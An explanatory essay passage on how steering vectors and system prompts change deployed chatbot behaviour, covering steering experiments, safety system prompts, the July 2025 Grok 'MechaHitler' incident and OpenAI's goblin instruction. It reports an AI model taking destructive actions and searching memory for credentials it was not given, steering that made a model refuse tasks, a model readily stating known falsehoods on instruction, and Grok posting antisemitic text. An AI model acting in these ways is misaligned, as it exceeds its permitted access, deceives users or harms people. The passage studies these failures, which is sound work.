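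These results have stronger support than those of most steering experiments because unsteered sessions showed the same pattern. Positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative ones less active, shortly before destructive actions than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think. The scenarios came from real work rather than fiction. But the researchers selected sessions that had already gone wrong, so the experiment can't measure how often steering would cause damage in ordinary use.

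In one of the sessions, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Both positive and negative steering along a direction for "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour. With negative steering, the model did the task by ordinary means, apparently without considering the search, while with positive steering it more often called the task unsafe and refused.

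In some other cases, moderate positive steering increased misconduct and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the direction represents both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad, and that the second part has more effect at high strengths. Hewitt had to search for vectors whose meaning changed with strength, but here the researchers saw a similar reversal with a direction they had chosen for its apparent meaning.

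When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to limit the model's help with developing frontier AI models by changing users' prompts, adding steering vectors or using similar methods. It did not plan to tell users, so a user who received a bad answer could not have known whether steering had caused it. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism and now visibly switches such requests to a weaker model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models confirms that it changed these safeguards.

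### System prompts in deployed Claude models

Companies can test a system prompt by comparing the same model with and without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai, the company's chat website, improved the handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same for the newer model.

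When it judged the harm to be low, the newer model was also more likely than its recent predecessors to follow system prompts that asked it to state things it knew to be false. The two findings are compatible, because following a system prompt closely makes a model behave better when the instructions are good and worse when they are bad.

### The Grok incident

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice in the preceding days. Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims.

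In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that the second change happened by accident when a code update late on July 7 added outdated instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The Decoder reports that these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. They also included directions not to avoid politically incorrect statements and not to follow mainstream opinion blindly. The update was active for 16 hours.

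xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in the apology reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is plausible if it means that the company had not changed the model, but the model still wrote the posts. Another model might have refused to follow the same instructions into praise of Hitler, just as only some of the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment picked up bad habits from the same harmful examples.

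The timing fits xAI's explanation, since the worst posts came within a day of the accidental update. But the update might not have been enough without the public change a few days earlier, because both sets of instructions encouraged politically incorrect statements. The recovery doesn't separate their effects either, because xAI took Grok offline, removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published a new prompt. A better test would give the same model the same posts under each set of instructions separately and under both together.

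If xAI is right about the cause, the incident closely resembles what Liu and colleagues found with Gemini, where harmful text had a strong effect only when the prompt also invited the model to continue it. The extremist posts would be the harmful text, and the instruction to mirror their tone would be the invitation. Matching the tone of a conversation usually makes a chatbot more engaging, but in a conversation with extremists it means producing extremist text. This would explain the incident without assuming that the model's representations of friendliness and hatred overlap.

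The incident also affected later answers through web search. On July 15, xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. It said that the model, when asked for its opinion, had searched for what xAI or Musk thought. Willison (2025) reported that the company changed the prompts to stop both behaviors. In the surname case, the model used text that a chatbot had produced under different instructions as evidence.

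### OpenAI's instruction against goblins

A less serious case from 2026 is better documented. OpenAI's models had started using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. The personality's system prompt included instructions to use playful language and show enthusiasm for science, but none to mention goblins.

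The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins in them, so the word was about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it. The prompt only partly explains the difference. OpenAI had also trained the model to follow the Nerdy prompt by rewarding suitable answers, and the reward favoured answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins got higher rewards than answers to the same tasks that didn't.

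OpenAI gave this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The company thinks later training on the model's own answers helped spread the habit. A developer who saw only the finished model might have blamed the Nerdy prompt, and could not have discovered the faulty reward by rewording that prompt.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 although it never had the Nerdy personality. The company therefore added an instruction not to talk about goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found that the instruction appears more than once and also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

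The instruction addresses the habit without removing its cause from the model's weights. OpenAI did not report how much the instruction reduced mentions of goblins or whether it had side effects. The company published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users can compare Codex with and without it on the same tasks. They could also check whether the ban makes the agent less playful in general, which might happen if the model treats goblins as part of a nerdy personality.
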